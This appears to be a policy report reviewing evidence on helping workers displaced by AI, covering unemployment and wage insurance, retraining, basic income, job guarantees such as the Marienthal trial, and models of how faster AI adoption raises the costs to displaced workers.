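When benefits are extended, unemployment can last longer because people keep looking for work, rather than because they turn down jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) cites American studies in which extensions kept people from leaving the labour force but had little effect on how quickly they found jobs. A 58-year-old man who keeps applying because his benefits continue counts as unemployed for longer, but without them he might have stopped looking.

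Giving unemployed people more time to search for a job doesn't seem to raise their pay much. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study in which nine more weeks of benefits raised wages in the next job by 0.5%, and a German study in which longer benefits lowered wages. Unemployment insurance mainly helps by letting people keep buying food and medicine.

### Benefits and suicide

More generous benefits may also prevent some suicides. Cylus and colleagues found that when unemployment rose in American states between 1968 and 2008, suicide increased less where benefits were higher, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Another review, *The Role of Unemployment, Financial Hardship, and Economic Recession on Suicidal Behaviors*, describes six studies of countries or states that together link government support for unemployed people to fewer suicides.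 *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* summarizes research on 24 European countries, which found that unemployment was less strongly linked to male suicide where governments spent more on training and job-search help.

Comparing places can be misleading, though. *The Health Effects of US Unemployment Insurance Policy* tracked 16,108 older Americans and found less heart disease in states with higher benefits. But when a state changed its benefits, its residents' risk did not change noticeably, so the generous states were probably healthier for other reasons. The suicide studies that compare whole countries could have the same problem.

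Changes in policy provide better evidence. Dow, Godøy and colleagues, in *Can Economic Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?*, examined what happened when states raised the minimum wage or the earned income tax credit, which tops up low-paid workers' income. Among adults with little education, a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced suicides not involving drugs by 2.7%, and a 10% increase in the tax credit reduced them by 3.0%. Neither policy had a clear effect on deaths from drugs or alcohol, which fits the evidence that overdose deaths depend heavily on what dealers are selling. Both policies help people who have work, so they could make a badly paid new job more bearable but would do little for someone who can't find a job.

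### Topping up a lower wage

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. The American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. It covered up to half of the gap, for up to two years:

income = new pay + 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could receive another $5,000 a year, half the difference. Suppose Peter, a 52-year-old clerk earning $45,000, lost his job and took a warehouse job at $30,000 after searching for a year. He would get $7,500 a year. The two-year eligibility period began when his unemployment benefits ran out, six months before he started work, so he would have 18 months left, worth $11,250. But the programme paid no more than $10,000 in total, so his payments would stop after 16 months.

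That is little compensation for a loss that can last 20 years. The stronger argument for the programme is that it got people back to work sooner.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, when they became eligible for wage insurance. Other rules also change at 50, notably those for disability insurance. To account for this, they made the same comparison among workers whose layoffs the government had refused to attribute to trade, and subtracted the result.

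Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young for the programme, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from finding work about three months sooner. Eligible workers did not appear to settle for lower wages, but they were no more likely to move to a growing industry. The employment gain disappeared by the fourth year. The government more than recovered its costs through higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

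These effects are large for a programme that paid the average recipient about $5,600. They may depend on the programme's small scale, since fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible. If every displaced clerk in a city had the same incentive to find work quickly, many would compete for the same vacancies.

The programme excluded anyone under 50 and anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. A programmer whose salary fell from $120,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing, as would anyone who didn't find a job. Similar schemes abroad attracted few people. A Canadian trial required participants to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. Germany required people to apply before they started their new job. When researchers there told eligible workers about the scheme, awareness rose but take-up hardly did.

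### Retraining after a layoff

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered most people retraining. It paid for courses and extended unemployment benefits for up to three years if the worker trained. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, describes the program's best-known evaluation, from 2012, which found that participants had roughly caught up with similar unemployed people after four years but had not made up the pay they missed while studying. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But they stopped counting after four years, and many participants had finished their courses during the Great Recession.

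*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used a better comparison and covered a longer period. Government investigators decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some approved many more cases than others, so two groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Hyman used these differences to estimate the programme's effect on about 300,000 workers.

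People who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in pay while training, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly gains shrank, however, and by the tenth year the two groups were earning the same. The gains faded only in states where courses were short, perhaps because the skills those courses taught soon went out of date.

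In areas with high unemployment, the programme also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another area and 28 points more likely to change industry. The effect on moving is unusual, because few of the factory workers hit by Chinese imports moved away. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extended benefits about $15,000, typically for two years, so the public spent roughly as much as the workers gained. Hyman estimates a yearly return of between 0% and 9%.

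Wage insurance may be better value for older workers. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used records from Virginia and concluded that wage insurance may improve long-run employment and earnings about as much as training does.

The programme's greatest failure was that it reached so few people. Chinese competition may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s. Leibenluft reports that from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and that fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

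### Retraining people whose jobs are exposed to AI

The main federal training programme, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, pays for courses for laid-off and low-income adults. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared its trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Before 2020, trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned about $1,000 more per quarter than the comparison group. From 2022 to 2024 the gain was $3,000, mainly because trainees moved into less exposed work.

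Workers from AI-exposed occupations gained less from training when they aimed for another exposed occupation. In the study's first version, which Hyman, Lahey and colleagues published in August 2025, these workers gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the $1,470 average for all trainees from exposed occupations.

Some apparent successes also look fragile. The researchers rank legal workers as the most retrainable group because many of them moved into better-paid work that is even more exposed to AI. Some former paralegals became insurance claims clerks, the job Peter lost. Customer-service representatives, who rank near the bottom, often became truck drivers or movers. The study follows people for only nine months after training, too short to show which of these moves will last.

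The $3,000 may also be more than trainees can expect now. People who choose a course may be more determined than those who don't. The gains were largest when employers were short of staff, and hiring has since slowed. The trainees had earned about $40,000 a year beforehand, so the results may not apply to better-paid office workers.

Jacobs and Canedy, in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), were gloomier about the same federal programme. In 23 million records, they found that it rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. The two studies define exposure differently, and they probably also cover different kinds of help, since Hyman and colleagues counted only about 1.7 million occupational training spells over a longer period. Most people who turn to the programme never take a training course, though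 a good one may well help a clerk change occupation.

The most encouraging results come from randomized trials of sectoral training. This training prepares low-paid people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill, in fields such as health care and information technology. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four of these programmes in 2022 and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. But the programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a clerk who had become discouraged after a year of rejections might not have been admitted.

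### When helping one person costs another a job

Even a randomized trial can exaggerate what a programme achieves. Suppose 20 clerks are competing for ten jobs, and a programme coaches ten of them. The coached clerks get seven of the jobs and the others get three. In a trial, coaching would appear to raise employment from 30% to 70%, although ten clerks would have found work with or without the programme.

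A 2013 study by Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested whether helping some job seekers in France made it harder for others to find work. They offered job-search help to young, educated unemployed people and varied the share who got the offer by area. Those who got the offer were more likely to find steady work within eight months, but the advantage soon faded. Part of the gain came from jobs that would otherwise have gone to job seekers in the same areas who had not got the offer, mainly where the job market was weak.

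The same could happen with wage insurance or training if many clerks lost their jobs at once. The risk should be smaller when a course teaches skills that employers can't find, because its graduates fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty.

### Cash without conditions

Some people in the AI industry favour a universal basic income. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund a trial in which the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month.

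Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments made people about two percentage points less likely to work and cut their working week by a little over an hour. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients felt less stress and mental distress in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and OpenResearch did not choose them for having lost a job, so the results are weak evidence about a 57-year-old clerk who has just lost her salary. They suggest, though, that cash alone won't lastingly improve most people's mental health.

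Results from Brazil look better but are harder to interpret. *Relationship between the Bolsa Família national cash transfer programme and suicide incidence* reports a suicide rate of 6.6 per 100,000 among people aged 25 to 59 who received payments for poor families, and 12.3 among those who didn't. The gap remained when the researchers matched recipients with similar people. But families that manage to enrol may differ from others in ways the records don't show, and the gap is suspiciously large for modest payments.

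### Who signs up

A programme that people have to sign up for is likely to miss some of those who need it most. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which older people who lost their jobs were less likely than younger ones to retrain, move or change occupation. Older workers also tend to gain less from such programmes when they take part. In the federal training data, trainees from exposed occupations were better educated than other trainees.

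Pay and programme records don't include workers' mood, so these evaluations can't show whether distressed workers are less likely to apply. They probably are, since someone who sleeps badly and has stopped seeing friends may also put off choosing a course and filling in the forms. If so, the gains from retraining go disproportionately to workers who were coping well enough to start it.

### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

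Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022. As of March 2026, the program was no longer accepting new workers, and the Trump administration had proposed ending it permanently. Leibenluft notes that government officials, members of Congress and AI companies have still suggested it as a model for helping people displaced by AI. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending it to jobs lost to technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations.

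The programme's history is a reason not to require proof of what caused a layoff. In its first six years, officials received 26 applications and approved none. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, after the Reagan administration became stricter. Investigators also had to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. It would be at least as hard to decide whether a clerk lost her job because of software, high interest rates or overhiring.

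Basing eligibility on a list of occupations would avoid some disputes over whether AI caused a layoff. But if the list included receptionists and not shop assistants, a receptionist whose employer closed for reasons unrelated to AI might get more help than a shop assistant in the same position. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI. The bill wouldn't give workers any money. It could improve the statistics, but they would still depend on employers' own explanations.

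Leibenluft would rather improve support for everyone who loses a job and add extra help for harms specific to AI. Otherwise, a well-paid programmer replaced by software could receive far more than a cleaner laid off for another reason. The evidence on spending supports this approach and suggests Congress should start by making unemployment benefits last longer. Opening wage insurance to all displaced workers is also promising, although nobody has tested it on that scale. The case for a large expansion of training is weaker unless the courses are long enough to have lasting value and lead to jobs employers are struggling to fill.

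Most of this help is for people who have already had a job. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job at an insurer might get a place on a federal training course if her income is low enough. But she can't get unemployment benefits or wage insurance, because both are based on previous earnings.

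## Whether guaranteed jobs and psychological help restore well-being

A basic income could pay the rent for Peter, the small-town claims clerk, but he would still have nowhere to go on Monday morning. If unemployment harms people partly by taking away routine, status and company, a government might restore these by giving him a job. It could also pay for a course or a therapist to help him cope with rejection and keep applying.

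Cash may do more for well-being than the American trial of $1,000 a month suggests. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) describes a German trial in which people received €1,200 a month for three years. Their mental health, sense of purpose and satisfaction with life improved considerably, and much of the gain outlasted the payments. The brief suggests that results differ between trials because larger and more predictable payments let people make real changes to their lives. This explanation is doubtful because the American payments were nearly as large and lasted just as long. The German participants came from the wider population, so the trial provides little evidence about people who have been out of work for a year.

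### A job for everyone in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl. The municipality includes Marienthal, where Marie Jahoda and her colleagues had studied the effects of a mill closure ninety years earlier. After about eight weeks of training, participants could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise, at the minimum wage for their occupation. They could lose benefits for skipping the training. They could turn down the job without losing benefits, but nobody did.

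Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar age, sex, education, health and work history. They randomly chose one person from each pair to start training in October 2020, while the other had to wait until February 2021. They surveyed both groups that February. The first group had been able to start work in December, and the second had only just begun training.

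People in the first group averaged about €1,280 a month in income, compared with €890 for those still waiting. The table shows some other results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is always better.

| Outcome | Waiting group | First group | Probability of so large a gain by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work (index) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.1% |
| Well-being | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Social inclusion | 0.52 | 0.76 | 8% |
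| Freedom from depression symptoms | 0.64 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | 61% |

To calculate the last column, Kasy and Lehner had a computer reshuffle who went first within each pair 1,000 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups showed a gain at least as large as the real one. This tests only for improvement, and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double the smaller percentages, so even the result for well-being is borderline. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, which is too few to rule out a useful effect on depression or social inclusion.

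The clearest gain is in the index of benefits from work, which combines Jahoda's five benefits with freedom from financial strain. It is the average of six separate gains:

(0.199 + 0.138 + 0.111 + 0.085 + 0.063 + 0.050) / 6 = 0.108

Reduced financial strain accounts for the largest part of the total (0.199, or nearly a third), followed by social recognition, activity, social contact, shared purpose and structure for the day. Of the five non-financial benefits, only the gain in recognition was statistically significant by itself. The trial therefore supports Jahoda's general idea that a job provides more than money, but it is weak evidence for some of the specific benefits she listed.

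By February 2022 both groups had been offered jobs, so Kasy and Lehner compared them with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns. Participants still scored higher on the benefits of work and now also rated their social status higher. Depression and social inclusion again showed no clear improvement. This comparison is less reliable because only 30% of the people approached in the other towns responded, compared with 77% in Gramatneusiedl.

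People seem to have gained some of the benefit before they started their jobs. In February 2021, those in the waiting group rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, and were more likely to say that their lives had improved. This fits the German evidence that unemployment hurts people less when they expect a new job, although the training may also have helped.

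### Paid work compared with equal cash

The Austrian participants got a job and about €390 more a month, so the trial can't fully separate the effect of working from the effect of the money. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated the two in an experiment in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, who are not allowed to work formally there. They randomly divided 745 adults aged 18 to 45 into three groups. One did paid survey work, another received the same value in weekly cash without working, and the third got neither.

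*The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the experiment, reports that employment improved psychosocial well-being much more than cash, which brought no improvement on its own. Men gained the most from working. Of those who had jobs, 66% were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

Since the pay was equal, the extra gain must have come from something about the work. The comparison can't show whether that was the routine, the company of others or the feeling of being useful. Some people may also have offered to work for free because they hoped it would lead to another paid job.

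A few hours of survey work probably mean more to someone confined to a camp than they would to Peter, who can visit friends or take a class. But the experiment bears on Chan and colleagues' prediction that the stigma of unemployment will weaken if AI leaves nearly everyone out of work. The workers benefited even though many people in the camps had no job, so they were not simply escaping the shame of being jobless when most others work. Work might therefore keep some of its value even where unemployment is normal, although a job that few others can get may also bring status.

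### Useful work that nobody else is doing

A job that exists only to keep Peter busy might do little for his self-respect. Quinz (2026), in *Schauplatz Marienthal*, examined the work of the participants in Gramatneusiedl, who renovated flats, built benches for the football club, looked after the cemetery and digitised old photographs for the museum. Those who maintained the town's green spaces felt that their work mattered and that people appreciated it. Kasy and Lehner quote a 60-year-old man with several degrees who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years before the programme employed him to document the town's history.

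Participants also wanted to open a bicycle repair shop, a second-hand shop and a bakery, but these ideas failed because the programme was not allowed to compete with local businesses. The town had asked for school office staff and crossing guards, and never got them. The ban on competition protects existing jobs, but it also excludes much of the work that people are known to want, because they already pay for it. A job guarantee designed not to displace anyone is therefore more likely to invent work for its participants.

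The programme doesn't appear to have put many other people out of work. Kasy and Lehner compared unemployment in Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average for similar towns, with weights chosen so that the average matched Gramatneusiedl over the previous ten years. Short-term unemployment did not clearly rise. They calculate that they would have detected an increase if every guaranteed job had displaced an ordinary one, but they could have missed displacement on a smaller scale.

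The kind of workplace a subsidised jobs scheme offers may affect whether participants have work afterwards. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of one such scheme in Stockholm. Participants placed in fairly normal workplaces were more likely to be employed later, while those given specially created outdoor work, such as picking up litter, tended to return to unemployment.

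### Dependence on the state

People might also settle into guaranteed jobs and stop looking for ordinary ones. In Gramatneusiedl, participants worked an average of 555 more days over three and a half years than similar people elsewhere, and 518 of those extra days were in subsidised jobs. But moving people into regular employment was not the programme's main aim, and many participants had poor job prospects. On average, participants had spent nearly half of the previous ten years registered as unemployed.

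There was no sign that people stayed unemployed to qualify. Residents who had been out of work for less than nine months found jobs faster than those in the comparison towns.

A larger Austrian programme gives better evidence on dependence. In 2017, the government began offering long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years in a fully subsidised job. Ahammer and colleagues compared people on either side of the age limit. Four years after the programme began, when the subsidised jobs had long since ended, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job. About half of those who moved into unsubsidised work stayed with the employer that had hired them under the programme. Staying in a subsidised job for more than about 16 months brought no further gain, so a time limit could reduce both dependence and cost.

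The programme had no measurable effect on health-care use, although the health records covered only one state and the first 17 months. This fits the weak results for depression in Gramatneusiedl. A guaranteed job can put people back in work without clearly improving their health.

Participants also depend on politicians' continued support. A new government suspended the programme for older workers after six months, though it honoured applications already submitted. If Peter's routine and standing in the town came from a guaranteed job, he could lose both after an election.

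### Stigma and cost

Economics for Inclusive Prosperity argues that a benefit open to everyone carries no stigma, because receiving it doesn't mark anyone as a failure. But Gramatneusiedl's guarantee covered only the long-term unemployed, and Quinz reports that prejudice against them made the municipality wary of cooperating at first. Trust grew as residents saw the results of the participants' work. A guarantee that started sooner after a layoff would probably carry less stigma, but it would also pay for jobs for people like Joan, who found work in three weeks without help.

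The programme's cost looks modest. INET Oxford (2023), a research institute, had forecast that it would cost no more than paying unemployment benefits. The version of the evaluation that a journal accepted in February, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 per participant per month and the increase in participants' income at €102. If a euro is worth as much to a participant as to the public purse, the programme is worthwhile as long as its other benefits are worth at least

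€237 − €102 = €135 a month for each person

That seems a reasonable price for a large gain in well-being, but the figure depends on Austria's benefit system. Unemployed Austrians can receive means-tested support indefinitely, so the state saves on benefits when they start a guaranteed job. In the 2025 draft, spending on employment programmes was €731 a month higher per person than in the comparison towns, and lower benefit payments offset €489 of that. American benefits run out much sooner, so a similar programme in the United States would save much less this way.

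A guaranteed job also wouldn't replace a clerk's old salary. The Austrian jobs paid around €1,500 a month for full-time work, less than half the average wage in the municipality. Finding suitable work for just over 100 people in a small town sometimes took long negotiations, which suggests that creating thousands of worthwhile jobs in a city within a few months would be very hard. Vienna.at reports that the Austrian government is planning more subsidised jobs for people aged 55 and over in 2026 and 2027, which may show how well the idea works on a larger scale.

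### A week of job-search training

In the 1980s and 1990s, psychologists at the University of Michigan, including Amiram Vinokur and Richard Price, tested a much cheaper form of help. Their JOBS programme brought together small groups of people who had recently lost their jobs. The later version consisted of five half-day sessions.

Participants in the course first worked out which of their skills an employer would want and how an employer would see their weaknesses. They then practised finding vacancies through friends and former colleagues, worked on their applications, and later rehearsed interviews with one another. Throughout the week, two trainers had them anticipate setbacks, such as a series of rejections, and plan how they would respond. The researchers called this inoculation because it exposed people to a mild form of disappointment before they faced actual setbacks.

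In a trial published in 1995, Vinokur, Price and Yaacov Schul randomly assigned 1,801 people to either an invitation to the course or a booklet of job-search advice. They had already rated each person's risk of depression from current symptoms, financial strain and lack of assertiveness. The course mainly helped those at high risk, improving both their mental health and their chances of finding work. In a follow-up two years after the job loss, people invited to the course were more likely to be working, earned more, had fewer symptoms of depression and were less likely to have had a major depressive episode in the past year. A Finnish version of the course also reduced symptoms of depression.

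An earlier JOBS trial had shown the same pattern, and the researchers designed the second one to test it, so this result is less likely to be due to chance than subgroup findings often are. A bigger limitation is that nearly half of those invited never attended. Some participants may also have taken jobs that other job seekers would have got, as in the French trial of job-search help.

### Choosing whom to help

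If the course mainly helps people at high risk, it makes sense to offer them places first. In the earlier example, 44 of the 200 people whom a questionnaire flagged would become depressed, compared with 20 of 200 chosen at random. Suppose the course prevents a quarter of these cases:

with screening: 0.25 × 44 = 11 cases prevented

with 200 people chosen at random: 0.25 × 20 = 5 cases prevented

Screening doubles the benefit of the same 200 places. But it misses more than half of the people who will become depressed, so a programme with enough places should admit anyone who wants to come.

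The risk score in the JOBS trials partly reflected financial strain, so a high score was not purely a sign of a fragile personality, and a benefit payment could move someone out of the high-risk group. The researchers measured risk after people had lost their jobs. An employer that screened its staff before a layoff could use the answers to decide whom to dismiss, so it would be safer for an employment office or a doctor to do the screening after the layoff.

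### Therapy and the charge of medicalising job loss

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that keep their mood low or stop them from acting. After forty rejections, Peter may have concluded that no one will ever hire him. A therapist would ask him what else could explain the rejections and help him plan his next application.

In a study published in 1997, Judith Proudfoot and colleagues tested group training based on CBT with long-term unemployed professionals in Britain. The comparison group attended a similar programme that offered social support instead. Four months after the training ended, 34% of the CBT group had found full-time work, compared with 13% of the comparison group. The participants were professionals who had volunteered, so the training might do less for people with fewer jobs open to them.

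Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. In a 2020 Cochrane review, Marja Hult and colleagues found that combining therapy with job-search training increased the share of people who found work by about 12% (for example, from 50 in 100 to 56 in 100). They rated the evidence on therapy alone as very uncertain.

Critics object that psychological help for displaced workers treats an economic problem as a personal disorder. If 20 clerks are competing for ten jobs, therapy won't create more jobs, and offering it may suggest to the ten who miss out that something is wrong with them. Governments could also use it as an excuse to spend less on benefits, even though money and job prospects have predicted who suffers better than personality has.

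This is a good argument against offering therapy instead of money or jobs, but not against offering it as well. A builder who breaks his leg because his employer ignored safety rules needs a doctor as well as compensation. Depression needs treatment too, even when a layoff caused it. Therapy also doesn't have to encourage self-blame. A good therapist could help Peter see that he is out of work because his town has no other insurer, not because he is worthless.

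The objection is stronger when the help is compulsory. If the employment office cut Peter's benefits because he missed a therapy session, it would add to the financial strain that may have contributed to his depression.

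## Why faster adoption can cost displaced workers more

Training colleges, employment advisers and job-guarantee schemes can each take only so many people at a time. If a city's insurers lay off their clerks over fifteen years, each year's group may find courses and jobs before the next arrives. If the same layoffs happen within four years, many clerks will have to wait, and some will stop looking for work. In November 2026, Levy Yeyati modelled this problem by varying only how quickly employers adopt AI, while holding constant the amount of work it eventually takes over.

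### The same layoffs in less time

In the model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while few employers use the technology, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again when few are left to adopt it:

yearly growth in adoption = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of eventual adoption that has happened, and κ sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/κ years, where 4.39 is the natural logarithm of 81. Levy Yeyati compares a slow path (κ = 0.30), which takes 14.6 years, with a fast one (κ = 1), which takes 4.4.

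He assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of all work, so the share of the workforce losing their jobs each year is 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a). It peaks when a is one half:

slow path: 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.6% of the workforce a year

fast path: 0.35 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8.75% of the workforce a year

In a hypothetical city with 100,000 workers where adoption has reached 10%, another 31,500 people will lose their jobs on either path. At the peak, the slow path displaces 2,625 of them a year and the fast path 8,750.

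Even the slow path would be a severe shock. At its peak, it would displace about 4.5 million people a year in an American workforce of roughly 170 million. In the latest government count, employers displaced 7.4 million people for all reasons combined over three years, or about 2.5 million a year.

### A queue for new jobs

Adjustment capacity is the number of displaced workers whom training, job search and hiring can return to work in a year. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets it equal to the peak of the slow path, which is 2,625 people a year in this city. If U people are waiting and capacity is Z, then

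people returning to work each year = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

The 1.26 comes from federal training records. It means that without crowding, a person would take an average of about nine and a half months to finish a course and find work. As more people wait, the number returning to work approaches the ceiling and each person's wait grows.

| People waiting | Returning to work each year | Average wait at that rate |
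|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 5,000 | 2,390 | 2.1 years |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 3.8 years |

While adoption rises from 10% to 90%, 28,000 people in the city lose their jobs. On the slow path, the city could return up to 38,000 people to work in that time. On the fast path it could return only about 11,500, so at least 16,000 would still be waiting or have given up.

Workers in the model can give up by taking early retirement or disability benefits. They get this chance about once every three and a half years, and take it if leaving is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because workers wait longer for their next pay cheque, and because retrained workers enter their new occupations together, which pushes down pay there.

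Levy Yeyati used a 2024 survey of displaced Americans to estimate how readily people leave the labour force. By his measure, 4% of those aged 20 to 34 had left, as had 6% of those aged 35 to 54 and 18% of those aged 55 to 67, an average of 8%. He also used a study in which long-term unemployed people had a 9.3% chance of leaving the labour force each month, and ten more weeks of unemployment benefits cut that chance by half a percentage point.

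He chose the model's settings so that 8% of displaced workers leave for good on the slow path. The model then gives a figure of 26% for the fast path. In the city of 100,000, that is about 8,200 people instead of 2,500, although AI has taken over the same amount of work in both cases.

The 8% figure is rough because the survey recorded people's status at only one moment, and some of those who had left may have gone back to work later.

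### How one layoff delays other people

Suppose 5,000 people are waiting in the city and one more clerk joins them. Like everyone else in the queue, she returns to work at a rate of 0.48 per year. But the total number of people returning rises by only 0.11 per year, because the system is nearly full. Her arrival delays the others, lowering their combined return rate by the remaining 0.37 per year.

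Levy Yeyati estimates that one extra layoff at the peak of the slow path costs the person laid off the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings, and costs other displaced workers 1.29 years. The cost to others, which economists call an externality, would be 0.31 years if capacity were twice as large and 1.85 years if it were half as large.

An extra layoff five years after the peak costs others 0.46 years of earnings in present value, down from 1.29 at the peak. Discounting alone would reduce the figure only to about 1.06, so most of the drop comes from a shorter queue.

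An employer has no reason to take these costs to workers into account. If average earnings are $60,000, a layoff at the peak costs workers about $151,000 in total, including the clerk's own loss, while the same layoff five years later costs them $73,000. An insurer that would gain $40,000 by automating the job at the peak instead of waiting would go ahead, even though the earlier date costs workers an extra $78,000.

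### The productivity gain that would justify the faster path

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much AI would have to raise output per worker, in total and not per year, for the fast path to break even with the slow one:

break-even gain = extra cost to displaced workers / value of getting each 1% gain sooner

He measures this in two ways. The market-output measure counts all the pay that people lose by waiting or by leaving the labour force. The welfare measure offsets part of that loss for those who leave by counting their free time, which he values at 58% of what they would have earned.

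| Capacity (share of workforce per year) | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

In the main scenario, people leaving the labour force account for 8.1 points of the 12.0, and time spent waiting or training for 3.8 (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Since the welfare measure counts only 42% of the loss from leaving, its threshold is

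0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 = 7.2

The threshold rises as capacity shrinks, but falls again when capacity is very scarce. At a capacity of 1.31%, about 24% of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45% on the fast one. At still lower capacities, so many people leave at either speed that going faster adds less harm. If 90 out of 100 people would leave on the slow path, the fast path could drive out at most ten more. Displaced workers in a country with hardly any retraining would do badly at any speed Levy Yeyati compares, so the lower threshold doesn't make fast automation safe there.

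Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three estimates of AI's total effect on productivity. One, based on the hours workers say AI saves them, is 1.4%. The other two, from the OECD, are 4.1% and 9.4%. In the main scenario, only the 9.4% estimate justifies the fast path on the welfare measure, and none of the three does on the market-output measure.

The eventual gain could be considerably larger than the OECD estimated in 2024, because AI has improved so much since then. But more capable AI would probably also replace more workers. The welfare threshold is 7.2% if AI automates 35% of work, but it would rise to 9.9% if AI automated 45% and fall to 3.8% if AI automated 25%.

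### Borrowing, moving and retiring

Speed might also matter because it is hard to borrow without a job, which is the focus of *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024). Peter could repay a loan out of his later wages, but no bank will give him one. An extra $1,000 this year is therefore worth far more to him than $1,000 in five years. His old employer can borrow, so it weighs this year's income against later income at the market interest rate when it decides how soon to automate. The result is too much automation too early, even by the standards of a government that gives no extra weight to equality.

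Using American wages since 1980, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that it would be best to slow automation so that its first half takes 22 years instead of 16. That would benefit workers in automated occupations as much as a 0.80% rise in their spending. Other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%, leaving an overall gain of 0.20%. An earlier draft put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit depends on how they build the model. They also calculate that giving the average affected worker about $20,000 would help that group as much as slowing automation.

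*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models workers as leaving routine jobs at a steady 2.7% a year, however many others are leaving. At that rate, 89% would still be in the same kind of work after 4.4 years, and 67% after 14.6 years. Speed matters because when pay falls suddenly, fewer workers have had time to leave.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that governments should temporarily slow the adoption of a new technology, but they find no overall benefit from slowing improvements in the technology itself. Suppose that software can do the work of a $50,000 clerk for $49,000 at one insurer and for $10,000 at another. A small temporary tax on the software would delay adoption only at the first insurer, which would forgo savings of $1,000 a year. Slower development of the software would also delay adoption at the second insurer, which would forgo savings of $40,000 a year.

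They apply the same reasoning to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in the two years from 1990. They estimate that under the best policy, tariffs in 2000 would still have been a quarter of their original level. A reform as fast as Colombia's would have made sense only if workers could leave the affected industries at about 20% a year, but the actual rate was about 3%.

In some transitions, most of the adjustment comes from young people starting their careers. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men's work changed after the factory innovations of the early 1900s and after computing began to spread in 1980. Many men already had the skills for factory jobs, and both older and younger men moved into those jobs within twenty years. In computing-intensive occupations, pay rose soon after 1980, but employment didn't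 grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000. Nearly all the growth came from younger men.

If AI creates jobs that need unfamiliar skills, most of those jobs may go to people who were never claims clerks. Replacing one generation of workers with another takes a long time. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 37% of clerks would retire during a 14.6-year transition, but only 11% during a 4.4-year transition.

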